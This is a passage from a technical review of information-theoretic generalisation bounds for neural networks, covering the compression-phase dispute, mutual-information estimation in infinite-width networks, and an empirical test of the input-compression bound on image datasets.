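They doubt that I(φ;S) stays roughly constant as the training set grows, since both the sample and the trained encoder change with n. This objection is fair against anyone who applies the short form √((I(X;Z|Y) + 1)/n) to learned encoders, but Kawaguchi and colleagues give that form only for fixed encoders and keep I(φ;S) as a separate term for learned ones. Even with that term, the bound does not approach zero if I(φ;S) grows in proportion to n, as it does for an encoder that memorises its examples.

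Sefidgaran and colleagues also point out that G₂ contains two further entropies, H(Z|X,Y) and H(φ|S), which measure the randomness of the encoder and of training. Adding them to the main terms gives

I(X;Z|Y) + H(Z|X,Y) = H(Z|Y)

I(φ;S) + H(φ|S) = H(φ)

so the bound really depends on H(Z|Y) + H(φ), and not on mutual information. Take the encoder that groups the four images by animal, and let its output flip at random one time in ten. I(X;Z|Y) stays at zero, but H(Z|Y) rises from 0 to 0.47 bits. Noise reduces the total information in a representation, but here it makes the bound worse.

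The appendix to Kawaguchi and colleagues' paper contains a partial answer. Most networks are deterministic in use, so H(Z|X,Y) is zero, and H(φ|S) is also zero if the random seed is treated as fixed. Each entropy then equals the corresponding mutual information, so the objection does not weaken the theorem for such networks. However, the encoder's term is then the full entropy of its trained weights, which can be nearly as large as the number of bits used to store them. Random training can lower I(φ;S), but the bound then adds the randomness back through H(φ|S).

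The most damaging objection is that the bound is small only if the classifier already does well on most clusters, including those with no training examples, which is what a generalisation bound is supposed to establish. The problem comes from the factor G₃. For each class, add up the trained classifier's loss over the typical clusters, weighting each cluster by the square root of its probability. G₃ is the largest of these totals. Suppose there are two classes, each with 215 equally likely clusters. If the classifier gets every cluster of one class wrong, G₃ is about 29. If it gets at most 5% of the clusters in each class wrong, G₃ is about 1.5.

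Kawaguchi and colleagues prove that G₃ is bounded by a constant if the clusters' contributions to it, sorted from largest to smallest, fall off quickly enough. Sefidgaran and colleagues reply that the contributions may not fall off that quickly, and that G₃ could then grow as fast as the number of clusters. In fact it can grow no faster than the square root of that number, because the probabilities add up to at most 1. But the number of clusters is roughly 2^H(Z|Y), so even its square root brings back the exponential term the theorem was meant to remove.

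### Describing the representations of training and new examples together

Sefidgaran and colleagues propose a different measure of compression. They take the n training examples and n held-out ghosts, and ask how long a description of all 2n representations has to be. The description may use the inputs, the labels and the encoder. However, it must use a symmetric prior, which gives the same probability to any two arrangements that differ only by swapping representations between examples with the same label. It therefore cannot favour representations that belong to the training set. For K classes, a simple form of their bound is

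expected gap ≤ 2 √( (2 × description length + K + 2) / n )

with the length in nats. The description is short if training examples and ghosts with the same label have similar representations, and long if the encoder treats them differently.

This measure distinguishes the two encoders in the odd-and-even example. The encoder that learned the real rule gives every odd number a 1 and every even number a 0. The labels then determine all the representations, so the description length is zero and the bound is 12.6 points for 1,000 examples. The memorising encoder gives a 1 to odd numbers in the training set and a 0 to nearly all the odd ghosts. If there are 20 odd numbers, ten from the training set and ten ghosts, a symmetric description has to specify which ten have a 1. Specifying one of the 184,756 possibilities takes 12.1 nats, which makes the bound vacuous. It remains vacuous for larger training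 sets because the description grows in proportion to n.

The bound holds for any classifier placed after the encoder, and a version based on lossy compression stays finite for deterministic encoders with continuous outputs. Like the bounds based on conditional mutual information, it needs ghost examples, which could also serve as a test set.

Sefidgaran and colleagues used the idea to design a training penalty. A common method, the variational information bottleneck, penalises representations for departing from one fixed normal distribution. They replaced this distribution with five for each class, updated during training. On CIFAR-10, with a small convolutional encoder and five runs per method, this raised test performance and narrowed the generalisation gap, each by about 2.5 percentage points. The experiment shows that the penalty can help, but it does not test whether the bound is close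 to the actual gap.

### The status of the original formula

For two-class tasks with features fixed beforehand, the original formula holds if the actual number of clusters replaces 2^I(X;Z). The two numbers are equal only if the encoder is deterministic and the clusters are equally likely. Otherwise the actual number can be far larger, and the unmodified formula can fail even when the features are fixed.

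The formula does not hold in general when the encoder is trained on the same examples. It might still hold for the encoders that ordinary training tends to find, if their clusters are even enough and depend little enough on the particular sample. No theorem described here proves this conjecture, so evidence for the formula in trained networks has to come from measurements of I(X;Z) and the generalisation gap.

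## Can the information in a network's representation be measured?

The mutual information I(X;Z) between the input X and the representation Z is much harder to measure than the generalisation gap, which only requires a test set. This is because in most ordinary networks the true value of I(X;Z) is either infinite or a constant that does not depend on the weights.

### Why the true value is infinite or constant

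A trained network is normally deterministic, so the same input always produces the same representation. Consider a single unit that computes Z = tanh(wX), where w is a non-zero weight and tanh maps any number into the range from −1 to 1. The function is strictly monotone, so X can be calculated exactly from Z. If X can be any real number, Z determines infinitely many digits of X, and the mutual information I(X;Z) is infinite. It is still infinite when w is tiny and all the outputs are almost equal. *On Information Plane Analyses of Neural Network Classifiers* (Geiger, 2020) cites a proof that the same holds for many common activation functions (the functions that units apply to their inputs).

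The alternative is to treat the N examples in a dataset as the only possible inputs, each equally likely. Their entropy is then log N, so I(X;Z) can be at most log N, and it usually equals log N. Goldfeld and colleagues point out that when the activation functions are strictly monotone, almost every choice of weights gives each example its own representation. Even a layer of two or three units can do this, because arbitrarily small differences in output are enough to tell examples apart. I(X;Z) is then the same in every layer, and training does not change it.

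Neither value is useful in the input-compression bound. If I(X;Z) is infinite, the bound sets no limit. If I(X;Z) is log₂ N bits for N training examples, the number of clusters, 2^I, is N, and the bound is about 71 percentage points for every network.

Computers round their numbers, but this hardly helps in measuring the information in a representation. Saxe, Bansal and colleagues (2018), in *On the information bottleneck theory of deep learning*, measured the information at full machine precision in a network with 4,096 possible inputs. In most layers it stayed at 12 bits (log₂ 4,096), the maximum for that many inputs. It fell only in the smallest layers, near the end of training.

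I(X;Z) is finite and can vary if units have only a few possible outputs, or if the network itself is random. For other networks, researchers get a usable number by sorting the outputs into bins or adding noise. The number then depends on the bins or noise they choose.

### The dispute over a compression phase

In *Opening the black box of Deep Neural Networks via Information*, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby (2017) trained small tanh networks, with at most 12 units per layer, on a two-class task with 4,096 possible inputs. They divided each unit's range into 30 equal bins and used the binned outputs to calculate each layer's information about the input and the label, for 50 random initialisations. The layers gained information about the label in the first few hundred passes through the data, then lost information about the input over thousands more. They called the later stage the compression phase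 and believed it was largely responsible for the absence of overfitting in deep learning.

They attributed the phase to the random fluctuations of stochastic gradient descent, which dominate the updates once the training error is small.

Saxe and colleagues reproduced the result and changed the activation function to ReLU, which outputs zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged. The compression phase disappeared, and information about the input rose throughout training. They found the same difference between tanh and ReLU with two other estimators, one based on added noise and one on distances between neighbouring points.

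Their explanation was that tanh outputs cannot go beyond −1 and 1. Weights tend to grow during training, which pushes more and more outputs to the two ends of the range, where they share a bin. An invented example with only four equal bins shows the effect. Let X be normally distributed with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

| Weight w | Where the outputs tanh(wX) fall | Binned information | True information |
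|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | Almost all in the two middle bins | 1.05 bits | Infinite |
| 0.8 | Evenly across all four | 2.00 bits | Infinite |
| 10 | Almost all in the two end bins | 1.26 bits | Infinite |

As the weight grows, the binned information in a tanh unit rises and then falls, although the unit never loses any information. ReLU outputs have no upper limit, so larger weights spread the positive outputs over more bins. The choice of bins also matters. When Saxe and colleagues made the bins narrower near −1 and 1, compression disappeared from most layers of the tanh network too.

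They also found that training on all the data at once, which involves no randomness, produced about as much compression as stochastic gradient descent. This undermines Shwartz-Ziv's defence of the bound for learned encoders, because that defence relies on the fluctuations caused by random batches.

Compression also did not reliably accompany generalisation in their experiments. A tanh network trained on 30% of the data overfitted while it compressed. Neither of two linear networks compressed, but one generalised well and the other overfitted badly. In another linear network, 70 of the 100 inputs were irrelevant to the task. The network lost information about those 70 while it was learning the task, without a separate compression phase. It gained more information about the other 30 than it lost, so the total rose.

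#### Noise that belongs to the measurement

Adding noise to measure information causes a further problem for the bound. In a network that computes w₂w₁X, the information in the hidden value w₁X can be measured by adding noise of variance 1. If X is normal with variance 1 and w₁ = 10, the result is 3.3 bits. Dividing w₁ by ten and multiplying w₂ by ten leaves the network's function, and therefore its generalisation, unchanged, but the measured information drops to 0.5 bits. Saxe and colleagues use an example of this kind to show that information measured with added noise cannot be a common measure for comparing networks.

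Goldfeld and colleagues avoided the problem by adding Gaussian noise to the output of every hidden unit, both in training and in use, so that I(X;Z) is a real property of the system. *The Information Bottleneck Problem and Its Applications in Machine Learning* (2020) contrasts this with earlier work, in which noise or binning was only part of the measurement. Small amounts of noise did little harm on MNIST. A network without noise made 50 errors on the validation set, compared with 51 at a noise level of 0.1 and 2,200 at a level of 0.5.

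In these noisy networks, the information sometimes fell during training, when examples of the same class moved so close together that the noise made them hard to tell apart. In deterministic networks, binned information followed the same clustering. Goldfeld and colleagues concluded that the earlier studies had measured clustering, because their networks were deterministic and could not compress information in the strict sense.

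They also found that a small network can compress when it uses leaky ReLU instead of tanh. Leaky ReLU shrinks negative inputs instead of setting them to zero, so it never levels off. But, like Saxe and colleagues, they found no simple link between compression and generalisation. Compression disappeared when they trained a tanh network with a penalty that kept its outputs away from the ends of their range, and test accuracy was 98%, compared with 97% without the penalty. Test loss rose late in training only in the network that compressed.

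### The replies, and two meanings of compression

Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby had already acknowledged in their 2017 paper that mutual information is insensitive to the complexity of a deterministic function. They proposed to fix this by treating the outputs of sigmoid units as probabilities, which makes the function random. Saxe and colleagues objected that the networks themselves had neither noise nor binning.

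Another reply, a 2019 study by Chelombiev and colleagues, adjusted the bins to the outputs of each layer at each stage of training. According to Geiger, the study found compression in some ReLU networks but not on average, and found it more consistently when training penalised large weights. It also found that compression in the final layer seemed to go with better generalisation. Geiger considers these results particularly difficult to interpret because the bins become narrower wherever the outputs cluster. In his thesis, Shwartz-Ziv accepts that compression can come earlier or later in training, depending on the initial weights.

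Of the 20 studies Geiger surveyed, nine had mixed results and five found no compression. He warns that results from different estimators are not comparable, so studies that seem to contradict each other may have measured different things. He also finds the evidence for a causal link between compression and generalisation less convincing than the evidence against one.

Estimates can violate the data processing inequality. In one network that Geiger describes, the estimate was lower for the third hidden layer, which had two units, than for the fourth, which had twelve. The argument that the last hidden layer gives the tightest bound relies on this inequality, so that argument may fail for estimated values.

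Much of this dispute does not affect the input-compression bound. In the dispute, "compression" means a fall in I(X;Z) during training, but the bound needs only a low value at the end. Geiger lists the infinite-width study described below as finding no compression, while Galloway and colleagues cite it as consistent with their own finding that both kinds of activation function compress the input. Both can be right if Geiger means a fall over time and Galloway and colleagues mean a low value. In the networks of Galloway and colleagues, the bound rises steadily throughout training, so there is no compression phase, but it often stays low enough to be informative.

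The problem of measurement does affect the bound, because its formula needs an actual number of bits.

### Infinitely wide networks

Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi (2019), in *Information in Infinite Ensembles of Infinitely-Wide Neural Networks*, instead used the random initial weights as the source of randomness. They considered the ensemble of all networks with the same architecture, training data and training procedure but different initial weights. Each network is deterministic, but someone who does not know which one produced an output Z cannot recover the exact input, so I(X;Z) can be finite without binning.

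For networks of infinite width, the distribution of Z has an exact formula based on two kernels, which are functions that measure how similarly the network processes two inputs.

- The Gaussian-process kernel K(x,x′) describes the networks before training. It is the covariance between the outputs for x and x′ over all random initialisations.
- The neural tangent kernel Θ(x,x′) describes the effect of training. It gives the rate at which a small training step on x′ changes the output for x, and it equals the inner product of the output's gradients with respect to the weights at the two inputs.

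Before training, the network's output is a sum of contributions from a huge number of hidden units, each with its own random weight. For a given input, this sum is normally distributed, for the same reason that the total of many dice rolls is approximately normal.

Training keeps the distribution normal. In an infinitely wide network each individual weight hardly moves, so Θ stays fixed and the network behaves as if it were linear in its weights. Let D be the training inputs, y their labels and z₀ the output before training. Write Θ_D and K_D for the tables of kernel values between all pairs of training inputs. If the loss is squared error and the training steps are infinitely small, the output for an input x after training time τ is

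z(x) = z₀(x) + A(x) ( y − z₀(D) )

A(x) = Θ(x,D) Θ_D⁻¹ ( Id − e^(−τΘ_D) )

where Id is the identity matrix. Each network starts with a random output and corrects it by a weighted sum of its initial errors on the training set. The weights in this sum, A(x), are the same for every network in the ensemble. The result is therefore a fixed number plus a weighted sum of jointly normal variables, which is itself normal. Its mean and variance are

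μ(x) = A(x) y

σ²(x) = K(x,x) − 2 A(x) K(D,x) + A(x) K_D A(x)ᵀ

Galloway and colleagues also add the regularisation coefficient λ to the diagonal of Θ_D. A case with one training example shows what these formulas do. Let its label be 1, let both kernels equal 1 between any input and itself, and let both equal 0.5 between the training input and some new input:

| | Output for the training input | Output for the new input |
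|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0 ± 1 | 0 ± 1 |
| After unlimited training, λ = 0 | 1 ± 0 | 0.5 ± 0.87 |
| After unlimited training, λ = 0.5 | 0.67 ± 0.33 | 0.33 ± 0.88 |

The figure after ± is the standard deviation. Without regularisation, all networks in the ensemble end up with the same output for the training input, so their spread falls to zero. With a positive λ, some spread remains. The outputs for the new input keep most of their spread in both cases.

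Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi trained such ensembles on artificial data with 30 input dimensions, and to tell odd MNIST digits from even ones. On the artificial data, they found that the information remained "finite and quite small" even after unlimited training, although the networks overfitted late in training. With early stopping, many came close to the best possible trade-off between compression and prediction.

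This measure describes the ensemble, so it does not show how much information any single network keeps. The spread also depends on the distribution of the initial weights, and Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi could raise or lower the information by changing that distribution's variance. The randomness in the initial weights is at least part of how the networks are made, unlike bins chosen afterwards.

### Two estimates and a ceiling

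The formula gives p(z|x), the probability density of an output for a known input. Mutual information also requires p(z), the density of that output averaged over every possible input, which nobody knows. Both studies therefore average over a sample of N inputs. For each input xᵢ they take an output zᵢ from its distribution, and then calculate

lower estimate = average over i of log [ p(zᵢ|xᵢ) / ( (1/N) Σⱼ p(zᵢ|xⱼ) ) ]

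upper estimate = average over i of log [ p(zᵢ|xᵢ) / ( (1/(N−1)) Σⱼ≠ᵢ p(zᵢ|xⱼ) ) ]

The upper estimate differs from the lower one only in leaving xᵢ out of the average in the denominator. The true information lies between the two estimates when each is averaged over many samples.

Take the four images again, with a and b showing cats and c and d showing dogs. Suppose the outputs for cats and dogs are so far apart that they never overlap, but a and b have exactly the same distribution, as do c and d. An output from a then has some density p under a, the same density under b, and none under c or d. The lower estimate is log₂[ p / (2p/4) ] = log₂ 2, or 1 bit. The upper estimate is log₂[ p / (p/3) ] = log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits. Moving the two images of each pair apart gives the following values, averaged over the random outputs:

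| Distance within each pair, in standard deviations | Lower estimate | Upper estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 bits | 1.58 bits |
| 0.5 | 1.04 bits | 1.77 bits |
| 1 | 1.16 bits | 2.31 bits |
| 3 | 1.76 bits | 8.08 bits |

If these four images are the only possible inputs, the lower estimate is exactly right on average. The upper estimate is too high because a has only one near neighbour in the sample, b. The upper estimate becomes very large when even b's distribution rarely produces a's outputs.

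The lower estimate can never exceed log N, because its denominator always includes p(zᵢ|xᵢ)/N, which keeps the ratio at or below N. In the example the limit is 2 bits, and for 1,000 inputs it is 9.97 bits, or 6.91 nats. Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi plot the lower estimate with 1,000 inputs, so their curves would stay below 6.91 nats even if the true information were infinite. The formula for σ² is better evidence that the true information is finite, because under it inputs outside the training set keep some spread.

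Galloway and colleagues use the upper estimate, which is the cautious choice for a bound, and calculate it on the training inputs. Without regularisation, the spread at those inputs shrinks towards zero, so the upper estimate can grow very large. They discard every run in which it exceeds log N. This would remove the last two rows of the table in the example, and it removed 526 of 4,500 measurements on EuroSAT in one of their experiments.

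At the ceiling, there are as many clusters as training examples, and at 95% confidence the bound is

√( (N + 3) / 2N ) ≈ 0.71

for N between 250 and 2,000, the range they used. No bound above about 71 percentage points can survive the rule. The rule does not flatter the share of models that satisfy the bound, because every discarded run has a bound above 71 points, and a gap that large would require test accuracy below 29%. It does make the surviving bounds look tighter on average. It also removes the runs in which the network compressed least.

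A run can pass the rule and still have an uncertain bound. For one EuroSAT task with 1,000 training examples, Galloway and colleagues report both estimates:

| λ | Lower estimate | Upper estimate | Bound from lower estimate | Bound from upper estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 4.87 nats | 5.37 nats | 26.0% | 33.1% |
| 0.01 | 5.40 nats | 6.58 nats | 33.7% | 60.2% |
| 0.001 | 5.78 nats | 7.40 nats | 40.5% | 90.4% |

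The rule discards only the last row. In the middle row, the two estimates differ by 1.18 nats, which changes the number of clusters by a factor of more than three. One estimate gives an informative bound and the other a vacuous one.

### The weights can reveal everything while the output reveals little

Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi also calculated how much information the trained weights contain about the training data. Their expression includes the term τ · Tr Θ_D, where τ is training time and Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries, so this term grows in proportion to training time. They conclude that the information between weights and data tends to infinity, and that PAC-Bayes bounds become vacuous for these networks late in training, although such networks can generalise well.

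Their text describes the expression as an upper bound, while the printed inequality has the opposite sign. An upper bound that grows without limit would not prove that the information does. But a case with one training example supports their conclusion. Suppose the label y is normally distributed with variance 1, and a single weight θ, which starts at a random value θ₀ with the same distribution, is the network's output for that example. With Θ = 1, training gives

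θ = e^(−τ) θ₀ + (1 − e^(−τ)) y

The random part shrinks, so the label can be read from θ to more and more decimal places. The information θ contains about the label is ½ ln(1 + (e^τ − 1)²) nats, which soon becomes almost exactly τ and grows without limit. Meanwhile, the output for a new input keeps its spread, so I(X;Z) stays finite.

The following inference combines this result with the repaired bound of Kawaguchi and colleagues, which adds a term for the information the encoder contains about the training sample. In the infinite-width ensemble, Z is the network's output, so the encoder is the whole network. After unlimited training without regularisation, the added term is infinite and the repaired bound gives no guarantee. The original formula still gives a finite number, but only because it omits the term that would make it valid for learned encoders. A good match between that number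 and the measured gap would therefore be an empirical regularity that neither theorem explains.

Early stopping or a positive λ keeps the added term finite, though it may still be too large. In the one-example case, the information after unlimited training is ½ ln(1 + 1/λ²), or 2.3 nats at λ = 0.1. If every training example contributed that much, the ratio of information to examples would be 2.3, and the bound would exceed 100 percentage points even with its constants set to 1. Similar examples share much of their information, so the real total could be far lower. Another option is to count only the information that the output for a new input contains about the training data. Shwartz-Ziv and Alemi give an upper limit on this quantity that stays finite when the new input keeps its spread, but the repaired bound does not use it.

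### From infinite to finite networks

Galloway and colleagues advise caution in applying their conclusions to finite networks, citing studies showing that infinitely wide networks approximate finite ones less well as the number of training examples, the amount of regularisation or the depth increases. Their own experiments used at most 2,000 examples and five layers. Regularisation is a particular difficulty because increasing λ is also the most reliable way to lower the bound.

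Training a finite network can also change which inputs it treats as similar, and could do so in a way that depends on the particular sample. This cannot happen in the infinite-width limit, where Θ stays fixed. The counterexample with odd and even numbers, in which the encoder memorises its training set, relies on this kind of change, so infinite-width experiments leave out one way the bound could fail.

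Testing the bound on finite networks requires an estimate of I(X;Z) that is accurate to within about a bit. Goldfeld and colleagues have an estimator with proven accuracy for their noisy networks, but the number of samples it needs grows exponentially with the number of units in a layer. For a small network with at most ten units per hidden layer, their theorem required 4 billion samples for an error of about 0.8 nats, although 4 million were enough in practice. For a deterministic convolutional network trained on MNIST, they could only use binning, and even with two bins per unit the estimate stayed close to the natural logarithm of 10,000, the number of images.

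The same ceiling limits estimates in networks whose information is finite. *Information Plane Analysis of Binary Neural Networks* (2026) studies networks in which each unit outputs 0 or 1, so I(X;Z) equals the entropy of the layer's outputs. The obvious way to estimate this entropy is to count how often each pattern of 0s and 1s occurs. In a test on random patterns with 1,000 samples, this estimate began to fall below the true entropy at about eight units and eventually levelled off at log₂ 1,000, so a wide layer would seem to keep about 10 bits whatever its true entropy. *Layer-wise Input Recoverability in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) mentions a 2020 estimator for convolutional networks that did not scale to the widths of VGG or ResNet, two standard families of image classifiers.

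Other researchers train a second model to estimate the information. *Energy-Efficient Information Representation in MNIST Classification Using Biologically Inspired Learning* (2026) criticises binning as biased and sensitive to bin size. It instead attaches a variational autoencoder (a network that learns a noisy code for its input) to a frozen hidden layer. The noise comes from the attached network, so Saxe and colleagues' objection to noise added for measurement still applies. Newer general-purpose estimators include *FMMI* (2025), which uses flow matching (a method for training generative models), and *MIST* (2025), which uses supervised training.

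A better estimator can reduce the error when the true information is finite, but it cannot help when the information is infinite. *Lecture notes on Physics Informed Neural Networks, Neural Operators, and their applications* (2026) makes this point about deterministic networks, where getting a finite value generally requires an extra choice, such as binning or adding noise. Researchers testing the bound on a finite network would have to make that choice before looking at the generalisation gap, because otherwise they could adjust the noise until the bound fitted.

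## How well does the bound predict ordinary generalisation?

Galloway and colleagues tested the input-compression bound on thousands of infinite-width networks. For each network, they calculated the bound from the training data and checked whether the measured generalisation gap was smaller than the bound. Theory does not establish whether the bound holds for trained encoders like these.

In their 2022 preprint, Galloway and colleagues described their study as an attempt to falsify the bound. When the study appeared in a journal in January 2023, they changed "falsify" to "stress test" in the abstract but kept its claims, including that the bound is often tight for the best-performing models. The design and results below are from the preprint.

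### The two experiments

The images come from MNIST, FashionMNIST, SVHN, CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT, which have ten classes each. Every task uses only two classes, such as the digits 3 and 4.

| | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| Tasks per dataset | 9 (class 0 against 1, 1 against 2, and so on) | All 45 pairs of classes |
| Training examples | 250 to 2,000 | 1,000 or 2,000, depending on the dataset |
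| Regularisation coefficient λ | 1, 0.1, 0.01, 0.001 or 0.0001 | Any value from 0 to 2 |
| Depth | 1 to 5 layers | 1 to 5 layers |
| Activation function | ReLU or Erf | ReLU or Erf |
| Time of measurement | After 10², 10³, 10⁴, 10⁵ and 10⁶ training steps | After unlimited training |

Erf is an S-shaped function much like tanh. Galloway and colleagues drew the settings at random for each network. Experiment A has 100 networks per task, each measured five times, which gives up to 4,500 pairs of a bound and a gap for each dataset. They started measuring at 100 steps because the gap is usually small before then, which would make the test too easy. They also trained on all the data at once, so the experiments leave out batch size and learning rate, two settings that practitioners normally tune.

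On one EuroSAT task, classifying pasture against sea or lake with 500 training examples, the gap on ordinary test images stays below the bound throughout training. In the first few steps the network's accuracy is at chance, the gap is zero and the bound is below 7%. The bound then rises for the rest of training. It reaches about 50% after some 10,000 steps with λ = 0.1, and ends at 23% with λ = 0.5 and 15% with λ = 1.

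The results may not carry over to finite networks with larger training sets. Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) found in *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks* that wide networks trained on few examples have about the same error as infinitely wide ones, but do worse once the training set passes a critical size. *On the Disconnect Between Theory and Practice of Neural Networks* (2023) questions more generally how far neural-tangent-kernel theory should guide the choice of architectures and training methods.

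### How often the bound holds

The satisfaction rate is the share of networks whose gap lies below the bound. Galloway and colleagues calculated the bound at 95% confidence, so they expected a rate of about 95%. (A valid bound would normally do better than that, because its derivation overestimates the chance of failure.)

| Dataset | Experiment A | Experiment B |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100% | 100% |
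| FashionMNIST | 100% | 100% |
| EuroSAT | 93.6% | 95.0% |
| CIFAR-10 | 59.3% | 68.0% |
| SVHN | 44.5% | 27.0% |

The perfect score on MNIST is weak evidence for the bound. Even a representation that keeps no information has one cluster, so with 1,000 training examples the formula can never give less than √((1 + 3)/2000), or 4.5 percentage points. The largest gap among the MNIST networks in Experiment B was 2.8 points, so all of them would have satisfied the bound however much they compressed their inputs. On FashionMNIST the average gap was about 1.4 points, so most of those networks probably satisfied it for the same reason.

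The datasets with larger gaps are a better test. In Experiment B, the results for these datasets also depend heavily on the activation function:

| Dataset | Activation | Satisfaction rate | Mean gap | Largest gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN | Erf | 0.3% | 14.1 points | 35.7 points |
| SVHN | ReLU | 52.8% | 7.4 points | 24.8 points |
| CIFAR-10 | Erf | 47.6% | 8.5 points | 39.5 points |
| CIFAR-10 | ReLU | 86.5% | 5.4 points | 36.3 points |
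| EuroSAT | Erf | 90.0% | 2.1 points | 22.9 points |
| EuroSAT | ReLU | 99.5% | 5.1 points | 43.0 points |

With Erf on SVHN, the bound failed for almost every network. The mean gap was 14.1 points with 2,000 training examples, and a network with that gap satisfies the bound only if its representation keeps at least 6.3 bits of information about the input. If it keeps less, Tishby's argument implies that it should have generalised better. On EuroSAT, the Erf networks had smaller gaps than the ReLU networks but broke the bound more often, so their bounds must have tended to be lower. The bound calculated from the measured information seems to underestimate the gap for Erf in particular.

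About 3,300 of the 4,500 SVHN networks in Experiment B broke the bound, and chance cannot explain that many failures. The networks share 45 tasks, so they are not 4,500 independent tests, but the bound held for only 27% of them, far below the expected 95%. Underestimated information is also unlikely to explain the failures, because Galloway and colleagues used the higher of their two estimates. However, they calculated it on the training inputs, and a trained network's outputs on those can be distributed differently from its outputs on new images.

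By the preprint's own standard, these results falsify the formula as a general rule for infinite-width networks. They do not contradict the theorem for fixed features, because these networks do not meet its conditions. The NSF AI Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions, where one co-author worked, describes the study by Galloway and colleagues as the first demonstration that an information-theoretic bound of this kind "actually works in practice". That description fits three of the five datasets, but on two of those three the gaps were mostly too small to test the bound much.

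The rates also depend on how the gap is measured. When Galloway and colleagues used squared error instead of classification error in Experiment A, the rate on SVHN rose from 44.5% to 72.6%, while the rates on CIFAR-10 and EuroSAT fell to 48.7% and 88.1%.

The preprint gives inconsistent run counts for Experiment A. Its overall results list 2,237 valid runs for MNIST and 4,466 for FashionMNIST, but its task-by-task results add up to 4,474 for MNIST and 2,237 for FashionMNIST. The counts may have been swapped. The satisfaction rates are 100% on both datasets either way. The code could show which counts are correct, but AngusG's repository *input-compression-bound-study* (2022) seems to contain only a short readme.

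### Harder tasks fail more often

Within a dataset, the bound tends to fail on the tasks that the networks find hardest. In Experiment A, the satisfaction rates for CIFAR-10 tasks with two animals were 29% for birds against cats, 35% for cats against deer, 39% for deer against dogs, 41% for dogs against frogs and 68% for frogs against horses. The rates for the four tasks with at least one vehicle were between 74% and 97%, with horses against ships the highest.

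On EuroSAT, the bound held every time for six of the nine tasks in Experiment A and 97% of the time for a seventh. It held only 68% of the time for class 2 against 3 and 72% for class 6 against 7. Test accuracy for class 2 against 3 averaged 70.2%, with a standard deviation of only 2.2 points, compared with an average of 93.5% for class 0 against 1. Kendall's τ between training accuracy and the generalisation gap was 0.86 for class 2 against 3. Training accuracy kept rising while test accuracy stayed near 70%, so almost every improvement in training widened the gap. Galloway and colleagues describe test error rising steadily as training error fell.

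In such cases the networks are largely memorising. The bound should rise when that happens, but on these tasks it did not rise enough.

### Keeping only the accurate networks

Galloway and colleagues report that the bound holds at about the expected rate on all five datasets if we keep only the networks with high test accuracy. The overall rates also allow us to work out how the bound did on the networks they left out:

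| Dataset | Minimum test accuracy | Networks kept | Rate among these | Rate among the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SVHN, Experiment B | 80% | 682 of 4,500 | 94% | about 15% |
| CIFAR-10, Experiment B | 87% | 591 of 4,500 | 96% | about 64% |
| EuroSAT, Experiment A | 80% | 2,812 of 3,974 | 99% | about 80% |

Much of this improvement follows arithmetically from selecting networks by test accuracy. Training accuracy cannot exceed 100%, so a network with a test accuracy of at least 80% has a gap of at most 20 points, regardless of what information its representation keeps. At 87%, the limit is 13 points. On SVHN, where gaps reached 35.7 points, the filter necessarily removes the largest gaps. The filter does not guarantee that the bound holds, since the bound can be lower than 20 points, but any bound would look better after this selection.

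Galloway and colleagues also chose the thresholds after seeing the results, to keep the rate at which the bound holds near 95% while retaining as many networks as possible. The 96% rate on CIFAR-10 is therefore partly a result of how they chose the thresholds. They say in their discussion that the bound holds at the expected rate for networks with at least 70–80% test accuracy, but they used a threshold of 87% for CIFAR-10 in Experiment B.

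Anyone who can apply this filter already has a test set and does not need the bound. Galloway and colleagues recognise this problem and try selecting networks by training accuracy instead. In Experiment A, every network with 100% training accuracy satisfied the bound on MNIST, FashionMNIST, EuroSAT and SVHN. On CIFAR-10, this selection raised the share of networks satisfying the bound from 59.3% to 72.6%. The SVHN result rests on only 20 of 3,923 networks, and the EuroSAT result on 353.

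This filter does not cap the gap, so the improvement is stronger evidence for the bound. But the improvement could also arise because networks that fit their training data more closely tend to keep more information about their inputs, which raises the bound and makes it easier to satisfy. Galloway and colleagues reply that both the bound and the gap still varied considerably among the EuroSAT networks with perfect training accuracy, so constant values do not explain the good result.

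### How close the bound comes to the gap

To judge tightness, Galloway and colleagues took the three networks with the highest test accuracy on each dataset and reported the one with the smallest bound. All values in the table are percentages or percentage points:

| Dataset | Gap, Experiment A | Bound, Experiment A | Gap, Experiment B | Bound, Experiment B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.0 | 11.2 | 0.0 | 12.1 |
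| FashionMNIST | −0.1 | 7.2 | −0.1 | 8.1 |
| SVHN | 24.6 | 28.0 | 9.3 | 21.1 |
| CIFAR-10 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 5.4 | 11.3 |
| EuroSAT | −0.9 | 25.6 | 0.0 | 22.6 |

All ten bounds are well below 50%, so none is vacuous. The bound comes closest to the actual result for CIFAR-10 in Experiment A, where the network classified 94.8% of its 1,966 training images correctly. The bound of 7.6 percentage points implies a test accuracy of at least 87.2%, and the actual accuracy was 89.2%. A guarantee this close would be remarkable for so few examples, but the bound failed in about 41% of runs on the same dataset, and someone without a test set could not tell whether it had failed for this network.

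The selection favours small values for both the gap and the bound, because high test accuracy limits the gap and Galloway and colleagues then picked the lowest of three bounds. The table therefore shows that the bound can be tight for a good network, but not how tight it usually is.

The EuroSAT network in Experiment A did slightly better on test images than on training images, yet its bound was 25.6 points. The formula implies that its representation kept about 8 bits about the input, or some 256 clusters. The CIFAR-10 network kept only about 4.3 bits, or 20 clusters, but had a larger gap. The extra information about the input evidently did no harm on EuroSAT. Across the five networks in Experiment A, the bound puts six of the ten pairs in the right order, for a τ of 0.2. Five networks are too few for a firm conclusion, but this result casts some doubt on the claim by Galloway and colleagues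 that the bound is close enough to the gap for comparing models.

They also compare their MNIST bound of roughly 10%, from fewer than 2,000 images, with Dziugaite and Roy's bound of around 20%, from 55,000. They add that a direct comparison is difficult because the networks differ. The tasks differ too, and telling two digits apart is easier than separating 0–4 from 5–9. The biggest difference is that only Dziugaite and Roy's bound is proved for the network it describes.

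### Random labels

Galloway and colleagues ran the random-label check in two ways, using a two-layer ReLU network and 1,000 training examples.

#### Changing the regularisation

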